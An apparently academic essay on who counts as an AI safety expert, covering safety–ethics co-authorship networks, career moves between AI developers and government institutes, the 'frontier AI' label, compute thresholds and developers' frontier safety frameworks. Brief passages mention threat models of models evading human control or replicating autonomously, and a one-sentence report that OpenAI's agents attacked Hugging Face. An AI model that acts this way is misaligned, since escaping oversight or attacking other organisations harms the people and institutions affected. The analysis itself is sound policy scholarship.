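In that network, 83.1 per cent of the ties between co-authors joined people on the same side. Two groups of equal size would reach about 50 per cent by chance. Roytburg and Miller take the result as the starkest evidence of a schism, but their method probably exaggerates the divide because it labels authors using the same papers that tie them together. A safety paper with six authors, for example, creates fifteen ties and makes all six more likely to be labelled as safety researchers. The network would therefore show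 some preference for one's own side even if people chose their collaborators without regard to field.

The network also has more crossover between the fields than the headline figure suggests, since 51 per cent of these repeat authors had published on both safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they treated this group when they calculated the 83.1 per cent, but they probably left them out or assigned each of them to one field.

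Roytburg and Miller also asked how many people the connection between the two sides depends on. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and counted how many chains ran through the best-connected authors. For comparison, they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random and left the network unchanged.

| | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
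|---|---|---|
| Chains running through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains running through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

A few dozen people connect the fields, but that is true of almost any research network, and shuffling the labels gives nearly the same result. The evidence that the connection is fragile has the same weakness. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of the top 1 per cent fell to zero, but this also happened with shuffled labels. The last row is better evidence of a real but modest gap.

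The study omits preprints, company reports and web forums, where much safety research appears. It therefore describes the part of the safety community closest to academia, and would miss a researcher who publishes only inside a company and then advises a minister.

Sociologists have begun to describe this other part of the field. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's August 2026 meeting, treats AI safety as a "space between fields", in which universities, companies, non-profits and governments exchange staff, money and prestige. It combines three studies, one of experiments that make speculative risks from rogue AI tangible, one of collaboration between researchers with hybrid credentials, and one of job advertisements. On this account, the field's ambiguity is useful because people can work together without agreeing on what safety expertise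 is. Only the abstract is public, and it gives no sample sizes or numerical results, so the argument is a promising hypothesis for now.

If this account is right, an AI safety expert is someone with a good reputation among several organizations at once, such as a company that wants research and a ministry that wants advice. It would then be a mistake to look for the field's true members.

### What "safety" covers

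Who counts as an AI safety expert also depends on how "AI safety" is defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, begin with a simple definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They observe that people in the field often talk as if this were false. Some define safety by catastrophic risks from future systems, and others treat it as a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the simple definition as the concept people would do best to have. Under this definition, research on bias, misinformation and privacy counts as safety research, and people have to judge each project on its merits.

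The choice of definition matters in practice because a government that sets up a "safety" office will look for staff among people already called safety experts. The simple definition would widen the search, but it would be little help in filling a particular post, since an expert on housing discrimination cannot test whether a model helps with making a pathogen, and the reverse is also true. A wide definition also doesn't settle how the office should divide its money between the two kinds of expert.

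American policy texts have used "safety" in both senses. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in which safety includes protection from discrimination, with California's bill SB 1047, which focused on mass casualties and very large financial damage, and a model could satisfy one and fail the other. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang calls safety a boundary object, something that different groups can share while each understands it differently.

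This was boundary work aimed at extending authority, like Tyndall's. Lazar and Nelson (2023) did something similar in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*. They argued that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies the technology together with the people and institutions around it, can limit the present and future dangers of advanced AI. Their argument implies that social scientists are safety experts too.

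Other critics reject the safety field's authority altogether. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the field to a group of ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they connect to eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on their argument to explain why the field struggles to address anti-Black racism. Torres, who belonged to the movement for ten years, told Hendrix that without these ideologies people would almost certainly not be discussing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. This history may explain why researchers chose certain questions, but it cannot show whether their answers are correct. Torres also acknowledges that many employees of AI companies do not share the ideologies or do not know of them.

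### Careers across companies, evaluators and governments

Several people with a background in AI safety have taken official posts. Paul Christiano, for example, ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he helped develop a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became METR, a private evaluator. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named him head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, to design and conduct tests of frontier models. In its announcement, the department presented his work at OpenAI and his part in founding outside evaluation as qualifications.

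The British institute recruited in a similar way. Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI before she became the institute's chief technology officer, and she later also became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had led safety research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, went from government to industry, joining Anthropic in 2025.

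Yoshua Bengio, an academic computer scientist in Montreal, chairs the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit. In 2024 the European Commission also appointed him to chair the working group on technical risk mitigation for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. He was therefore summarising what scientists know about the risks while helping to draft what companies should do about them.

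AI ethics has also had a route into government. Alondra Nelson, the sociologist who wrote the *Science* article with Seth Lazar, had been a leading architect of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Unlike the route from AI safety, hers did not go through a frontier developer.

These careers show that governments hiring people to test frontier models treated experience at a developer as a qualification, whereas an agency regulating chemicals might have treated it partly as a reason for caution. They also show that one person can carry a method from the company that first used it to a private evaluator and then to the state. The company's way of posing the problem can then become the official one without anyone intending it.

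These six careers do not show that any of these people favoured a former employer. Someone who has left a company may know better than anyone where its tests are weak. The careers also do not show how much an official's advice counted, since ministers can appoint experts and ignore them. Because they were selected for crossing institutions, they cannot show how common such careers are. To study these questions, a researcher would need the staff list of each institute, the previous employers of everyone on it, and a record of decisions in which a developer's interest differed from the public's.

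### The case for hiring insiders

People in the safety field answer the charge of insularity by saying that few others had the relevant knowledge. They were working on the risks of advanced AI when most academics showed little interest. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* points out that the foundations of modern AI came from universities, and that a university laboratory could in theory have made the breakthrough behind OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018, which took only a handful of chips to train. Companies later built far larger models that universities could not afford to train, and much of the practical knowledge of how these models behave stayed with the companies' staff. On this view, a government that refused to hire from developers or the small circle around them would have had almost nobody able to run the tests.

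This explanation of the hiring is persuasive. Testing a model for a dangerous ability takes skill, because a clumsy tester may miss one that a determined user would find. But the argument applies to only part of what the experts came to do. Someone who can draw an ability out of a model does not necessarily know which harms matter most, how institutions misuse a tool, or how much risk the public should bear. Scholars of discrimination, public administration and industrial accidents already knew a good deal about such questions and could contribute without access to a company's servers.

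The EPA faced a similar imbalance over CIIT's tissue-dose research, but it had toxicologists and outside reviewers who could dispute the laboratory's methods. A shortage of expertise therefore matters most where the government has nobody who can dispute what the company's former staff say.

The Transformer article accepts part of the criticism, suggesting that the researchers shed academia's baggage, and perhaps lost some of its strengths, by building their own intellectual world. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* notes the community's reliance on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers document their claims and share their materials publicly so that outsiders can check them. This would help critics who can read a technical evaluation more than critics who think the evaluation addresses the wrong question.

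### Attempts to join the two communities

*Studying People to Study AI* reports that the safety field has widened in response to its critics and now includes more research on governance and on whole systems. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe four ways people handle the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. Some attack the other side's legitimacy, and some refuse to discuss the differences. Others share conferences and committees but pursue separate agendas, for instance by agreeing that one group will handle fairness and the other alignment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour the fourth way, critical bridging, in which people state their disagreements openly and look for problems both sides can work on.

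In a comparison of the titles and abstracts of 1,770 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers, the ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harms, and the safety papers more with anticipating what future systems might do. Both dealt with transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could use the complete proceedings of two specialist conferences for ethics. Safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an existing collection with papers from selected researchers and organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. They therefore identified much of the safety research by who had produced it, whereas Roytburg and Miller had identified it by its vocabulary. Their list groups developers, an evaluator and a state body in one field, even though the evaluator and the state body are supposed to check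 the developers.

Roytburg and Miller suggest practical steps, such as conference review panels drawn from both communities and a shared benchmark that requires a model to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat social groups fairly. Unlike Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, they believe the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, and they point to separate conferences, departments and sources of money. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh set out to connect problems first and expect communities to follow, partly because studying the communities would require anthropological or sociological research beyond the scope of their paper. If Roytburg and Miller are right, a list of common problems will change little as long as different donors pay for the work and governments recruit from only one side.

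## The category "frontier AI" and the compute threshold

Some people who later joined government testing institutes had helped define what those institutes would test. In 2023 "frontier AI", until then a loose synonym for advanced AI, came to mean a group of models that governments intended to monitor. By the end of that year American officials had set a compute threshold for these models, and European negotiators soon wrote a different one into law.

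### How the term came to mean danger

Brigitte Nerlich's blog post *Frontier AI* (2023), published on Making Science Public in the weeks before the British government's AI Safety Summit, traces the phrase through dictionaries and databases. The *Oxford English Dictionary* had no entry for it, but recorded "frontier" as an adjective for pioneering technology, with a 1955 example about guided missiles. Nerlich found "frontier AI" in news reports from around 2018, often in Chinese sources. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported a minister's plan to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". An academic database gave only nine results, the earliest of which was a 2019 article on medicine by Chinese researchers. These writers meant little more than "advanced AI". The searches show that the phrase was in print well before 2023, but they cannot identify who first used it because they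 miss conversations and internal documents.

The link with danger came later. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) loosely defined frontier models as those that are close to or beyond the average capabilities of the best existing models, and that also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. It described such models as uniquely risky because more capable models offer more ways to cause harm and researchers understand new models less well. The paper treated risk as a consequence of being at the frontier but did not yet include it in the definition.

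*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier AI as very advanced foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities", meaning abilities that might seriously threaten public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data, and people can adapt them to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control.

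The word "could" matters because Anderljung and colleagues did not think that any broadly capable model of the time had these capabilities. Their category consisted of models that somebody might soon build, and they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might qualify. They excluded narrow systems and left the dangerous ones to more targeted laws. Researchers had already used one such system, a drug-discovery program, to find more than 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, some of them known chemical weapons.

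Eight of the paper's 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI company or its research arm: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere For AI. A ninth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. The lead author, Markus Anderljung, and three others belonged to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. The rest came mainly from universities and think tanks. Seven of the 24 had also co-written the May paper, including Jade Leung, who was still at OpenAI and later moved to the British institute.

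A note in the paper explained that being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim. Some of the group would have defined frontier development as any attempt to produce new and broad capabilities, so that nobody would need to judge a model's danger before deciding whether the rules applied to it. The group as a whole proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement by a public authority, possibly through licences. They also warned that regulators who depend on companies for expertise may write rules that favour industry, and recommended seeking detailed advice from academics and civil society before implementing the proposals.

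### The British taskforce and the Bletchley summit

The British government took up the new vocabulary within months. In April 2023 it had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. By September it had renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce, explaining the new name with a definition that closely matched one in a July blog post by Anderljung and two colleagues.

In October the government announced that its summit at Bletchley Park would seek a global consensus on the risks of frontier AI. Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who was taking part in the summit, replied on Twitter that ministers had "let the AI industry set the agenda". He added that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI" and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked him for the source of the claim about OpenAI. The first proper definition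 Ó hÉigeartaigh could find was in the July paper, most of whose authors were from outside OpenAI, though he understood that people had used the term earlier.

Nerlich's search supports Ó hÉigeartaigh on who coined the phrase, but Stilgoe's complaint about the agenda does not depend on that. OpenAI published the July paper on its own website, and in the same month it founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Companies therefore visibly helped give the term its new meaning, although academics and policy researchers helped too.

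The category also affected who attended the summit and what they discussed. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, British officials deliberately confined the summit to the safety of foundation models at the research frontier. They argued that existing forums, such as the G7's, dealt mainly with other aspects of AI or included mostly rich countries. The summit's guests included China, Kenya, Indonesia and Nigeria. Delegates discussed misuse, unexpected capabilities and "rogue AI", as well as the effects of AI's spread through society, such as discrimination and job losses.

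Everyday harms were on the agenda, but most of the civil society groups that came to London for the summit were not invited and met at the British Library instead. Many campaigners saw the summit's narrow scope as a takeover of AI safety by corporate interests. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues later argued that its attention to unforeseen capabilities and pre-release testing had crowded out the deeper question of who decides where and how companies develop the technology. The choice of topic had brought in more governments than usual but given civil society groups less say than they wanted.

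### Turning the category into a number

A definition based on danger is hard to enforce because a company cannot know what a model will be able to do before training it. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was too imprecise for law. They wanted a rule that developers could apply while still planning a model, so they looked to the inputs of training, particularly computing power, or compute.

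*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report, gives four practical reasons why compute attracts policymakers: officials can detect large concentrations of chips, deny people access to chips, and count them, and they have only a few suppliers to deal with.

The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. An Nvidia A100, a common AI processor, can carry out up to 312 trillion of these a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week (Heim and Koessler 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). At that speed, a thousand A100s would take about a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and ten thousand would reach 10²⁶ in the same time. Real training runs take longer because processors rarely work at their maximum speed.

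President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the higher number and the EU's AI Act, which followed in 2024, the lower one.

| | US executive order | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Legal effect | The company must report to the government | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" |
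| Main duties | Give notice of training, describe security measures, share the results of safety tests | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity |
| General-purpose models above the threshold in July 2024 | None officially reported | One officially reported, several more by estimate |

Anyone who knows the size of a model and of its training data can estimate its compute with a rule of thumb:

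*C* = 6*ND*

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model), and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor of six arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

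6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The Austrian regulator RTR gives about the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *Neu*, a German trade article. Llama 3's training compute was therefore nearly four times the European threshold but less than two-fifths of the American one. A model of this size would cross the European threshold after about 4 trillion training tokens and the American one after about 41 trillion.

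Neither legal text identifies who proposed its threshold or includes a calculation to support it. Heim and Koessler infer the reasons for each threshold from the models it covers. On their account, the American threshold targeted models beyond any that then existed, since those would have the least predictable capabilities. The European threshold also covered the best existing models, because some of these already showed warning signs and governments might want to verify companies' assurances about them.

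In an appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues suggest the American number, 10²⁶ FLOP, as an example of a possible threshold, without firmly recommending it. The paper came out almost four months before the order, so officials could have taken the number from it, but the match alone does not show that they did.

The appendix is more useful for showing why a compute threshold appealed to people. Such a threshold is simple and objective, and developers can check it in advance. It also tracks their ability to pay for compliance, since 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost roughly $100 million or more at the time. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to spare small companies and academics. The threshold therefore identified both possibly dangerous models and developers who could afford to be regulated.

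### Does compute track danger?

Sara Hooker, who co-wrote the July paper with 23 others, became a leading critic of these thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her argument that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are therefore likely to fail.

A capable model can stay below the threshold in several ways. Better algorithms produce the same abilities with less training compute. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which transfers much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Or a company can use more compute when the model runs, for example by letting it reason at length before answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) presents this last possibility as a threat to the whole approach, because a model below the threshold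 might then perform like one above it. Counting that compute too would be difficult because the total would depend on how each customer used the model.

Epoch AI, an outside research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier and less capable GPT-4.5. If the estimate is right, a compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

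A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. A regulator might then have to supervise many models that people no longer consider advanced.

Heim and Koessler, both at the Centre for the Governance of AI when they wrote, accept much of this and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They reply to Hooker that a threshold should serve only as a first filter for deciding which models officials examine, and that evaluations of each model should determine which safeguards it needs. They point out that the EPA similarly checks whether a contaminant at a polluted site exceeds a set concentration before starting a full risk assessment. European law also lets a company argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk.

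Using compute as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that it is imprecise, because a filter can flag some harmless models as long as a better test follows. The answer is weaker when a dangerous model stays below the threshold, because no further test follows automatically. The AI Act partly closes this gap by allowing the Commission to designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of users, but officials must first have some reason to suspect the model.

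There is also some disagreement about which compute to count. A recital in the AI Act includes all the compute a developer uses to improve a model before release. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, and they recommend the Frontier Model Forum's guidance on how to measure it. In 2024 they could argue that later fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent more compute. If developers shift more compute to later stages of training, the choice of method will decide whether some models fall under the law.

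### The European threshold in late 2026

President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act later used compute thresholds too. The EU kept its threshold, though governments and experts have pressed the Commission to change it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission was preparing in July 2025 to brief member states on a revision. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve their companies, and Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision.

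The following February, the review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises press coverage of an internal note. By April the Commission had not committed to a new threshold, although observers expected dozens of models to exceed the existing one within months. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) calls the issue an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market.

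The official text as of 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵, and this appears not to have changed by early October. The same article requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Heim and Koessler read the Act as targeting a group of models that changes over time, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. While the threshold stays at 10²⁵, Llama 3 is still presumed to pose a systemic risk two years after its release, however far newer models have surpassed it.

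The compute threshold now has more serious consequences than when negotiators chose it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

### Lobbying, counting and co-production

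Regulators' need for something they can count explains well why they chose compute. Wang, Barocas and two colleagues observe in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) that general-purpose models have no shared use. Officials who want to cover all of them are left with technical properties such as compute, which are easy to define and measure but often poor proxies for harm.

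But officials could have counted something else, such as users. The EU's Digital Services Act singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, and the AI Act lists users among its secondary criteria. A regulator who thought the main danger came from the number of people relying on a model would probably have started with users. Compute is the obvious choice only for someone who already thinks that the danger comes from a model's capabilities and that these grow with the scale of its training. Policymakers got this view from the papers of May and July 2023.

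Lobbying explains other parts of the story. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to protect their own companies, which is enough to explain their position. Developers could also easily accept an American threshold that no existing model had reached. But commercial interest does not predict that company employees would sign a proposal for licensing, or that the EU would choose a threshold that covered models already on sale. A threshold that costs $100 million to reach exempts smaller companies, so larger ones had little reason to welcome it as a burden on their rivals, although licences could still entrench the companies that hold them, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged.

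Co-production adds an explanation of how the regulated group came to exist. At the start of 2023, no law treated the developers of frontier models as a distinct class of company. Within two years, they had an industry body, a British taskforce had been named after their models, and American and European rules had given them special duties. The definition of a frontier model was unfinished when these institutions adopted it. The people who proposed it had called it too vague for law, and it became usable only when officials added a compute threshold, which also singled out companies able to bear the cost. Co-production is therefore useful here by the test set out at the start, which was whether the technical category was complete before the institution existed.

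This account fits the later American history less well, because the category outlasted the order that first gave it legal force. It is weakest on the specific thresholds. If drafting records showed that European officials chose 10²⁵ because it was a round figure just below GPT-4's estimated compute, the need for something countable would be enough to explain the number.

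## Frontier safety frameworks: when developers write the thresholds and the tests

A compute threshold can identify a model for closer examination, but someone still has to decide which abilities would make that model too dangerous to release as it is. Developers have mostly decided this themselves, in their frontier safety frameworks. Each framework sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Legislators later made frameworks compulsory but let developers keep writing the thresholds.

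### From a company policy to a legal duty

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. A week later the evaluator METR, then called ARC Evals, explained the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). In an RSP, a developer specifies which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until the protections improve. METR hoped to win over people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry, since a developer would stop only if tests found a danger.

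METR credits much of the idea to Paul Christiano, who later joined the American AI Safety Institute. In its launch announcement, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, particularly for help with evaluating autonomous capabilities. ARC Evals specialised in studying whether a model could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems, which its researchers called autonomous replication and adaptation. Anthropic made this one of its thresholds, so ARC Evals had helped to make official a danger that it was equipped to test for. But Anthropic kept the power to change the threshold, and in October 2024 reduced it to a "checkpoint" that only prompts more testing. It had concluded that such abilities, at the level it first had in mind, did not call for stricter safeguards.

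British officials took up the idea within weeks. In October 2023 the technology department published best practices for "responsible capability scaling". *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls them the most detailed guidance then available from an authoritative source and judges Anthropic's policy against them. Influence probably ran both ways, because an early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* cites emerging government policy, as well as ARC Evals, among the models it followed.

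METR stated that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) were no substitute for regulation, and reworded that passage in late October 2023 after readers worried that people would treat RSPs as a substitute. It also expected that regulators would benefit from the developers' practices and would have "people to hire" among the staff who had carried them out.

In May 2024 sixteen companies made the practice an international commitment by agreeing to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to a UK government press release, each company would publish a framework stating when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" and, in extreme cases, would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies would set the thresholds themselves, taking advice "as appropriate" from trusted actors, including their home governments.

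Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the frameworks contained capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, as having published nothing.

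California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act turned the promise into a legal duty to publish a framework, and the EU's code of practice expects signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. Under SB 53, a large developer must also comply with its framework, but the thresholds are those "used by the large frontier developer", so the state can enforce a rule that the company wrote. Anthropic (2026) claims, in announcing a new version of its policy, that the principles behind the voluntary frameworks helped inform these laws. The company has an interest in saying so, but the wording of SB 53 supports the claim, since the legislators described a kind of document that several developers had already published.

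### Threshold, evaluation, verdict, safeguard

A framework usually starts from a threat model, an account of how somebody might use an AI model to cause a catastrophe, or how the model might cause one by itself. The developer derives a capability threshold from this account. Testers then evaluate the model and try to draw out its full abilities, and someone judges from the results whether it has crossed the threshold. If it has, the developer must apply the matching safeguards, which include security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and filters that block dangerous requests.

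METR's survey quotes the thresholds at length. The table condenses how four developers describe help with weapons for people without great skill or resources.

| Developer and threshold | Who receives help | What they can then do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
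| Anthropic, "CBRN-3" (2025) | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, "CBRN uplift level 1" | Groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |
| Magic, "Biological Weapons Assistance" | A malicious non-expert | Synthesise a viable pandemic agent | Not stated |

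A model could cross one of these thresholds and not another. None of them is a test score, so somebody has to decide how much help is "meaningful" or "significant" and which results would show it.

Anthropic's 2023 policy tried to settle some of this in advance by prescribing particular evaluations and a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company dropped both in October 2024. Staff would instead write a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests might miss new risks or raise false alarms, and that nobody knew enough to justify a precise buffer. These are good reasons, but the change left more to the judgment of the people who make the decision.

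### OpenAI's cyber levels in 2026

OpenAI's framework has two main levels, and its 2026 cybersecurity decisions show all four steps in use. As METR quotes the framework, a model is High if its capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Critical if it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one, even if it does not plan to release the Critical model.

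In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity as a precaution, making it the company's first launch at that level (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached Critical. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026), and it began the release two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI gave the full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers.

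OpenAI defined the levels, and its internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind them. OpenAI also ran its own tests, judged the results and decided on the release. The UK AI Security Institute also tested a version of Astra before release, but it could not overrule the company's verdict.

In February and August, OpenAI acted before it had established that a model had crossed the threshold. American regulators had similarly presumed that formaldehyde was dangerous, but they did so under federal guidelines on when to make such presumptions, and opponents could challenge them in court. OpenAI decided for itself when doubt was enough to act, and did not need a regulator's approval.

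OpenAI gave Astra its most serious rating, Critical, and held back abilities that it could have sold, even though a simple conflict-of-interest account would predict that a company will judge its own product safe. Commercial interest may still explain the decision. A Critical rating also advertises a model's power, a restriction that a company designs may cost it less than one that a regulator imposes, and OpenAI was under scrutiny after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

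These motives explain why OpenAI wanted to appear careful, but not why it chose to block one kind of request while selling the model for other uses. That choice follows from the framework, in which danger consists of separate capabilities that a developer can measure and restrict one at a time. Someone who thought the main danger was how quickly companies release new systems, or how many people depend on them, would not have considered a filter on cyber requests adequate.

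### A laboratory trial and the usual tests

Developers' evaluations have shown signs of biological risk for some time. METR's survey cites OpenAI's finding that its deep research system, before safeguards were added, was "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily.

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial that measured something closer to the harm itself. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks in a biology laboratory, some with help from AI models and the rest with the internet alone. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, so access to models that answer examination questions well did not noticeably improve the novices' laboratory performance.

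If the two groups were of nearly equal size, these percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76, which is too few successes to show whether AI helped. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to about six points better, and an improvement of six points would nearly double the novices' success rate. The models also dated from mid-2025, and much stronger ones had been released by the time the results were published. The trial is therefore good evidence that test scores can overstate practical help, but it does little to show that current models are harmless.

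The trial, like CIIT's tissue-dose research on formaldehyde, suggested a lower risk than the usual method did. The EPA had to state publicly whether it accepted CIIT's data and why, but under a safety framework the developer decides how much weight to give such a trial.

Anthropic calls its position on biology a "zone of ambiguity". It can no longer argue strongly that the risk from its models is low, but the models' success on quick tests does not prove that the risk is high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, which it does not name, and found those results ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models arrive before such studies end. It had already applied its stricter safeguards in May 2025 and has kept them. That cautious decision rested more on a lack of evidence that the risk was low than on a finding that it was high.

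### What Anthropic changed about pausing

A framework also has to cover the case in which a developer cannot provide the required safeguards in time. Anthropic originally committed to pause in that case, and its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, described this commitment as perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's policy. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

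Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with narrower promises about "highly capable" models, defined for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it promises to delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, when a pause would disadvantage Anthropic most.

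Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that politicians have turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that no company can provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

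METR anticipated the problem of careless rivals in 2023. It suggested that a developer might continue if others posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted every other remedy, including lobbying hard for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state that its own work was no longer safe. Version 3.0 keeps part of this by requiring Anthropic to publish regular Risk Reports and acknowledge in them when it believes its models pose significant risks. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks others already impose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

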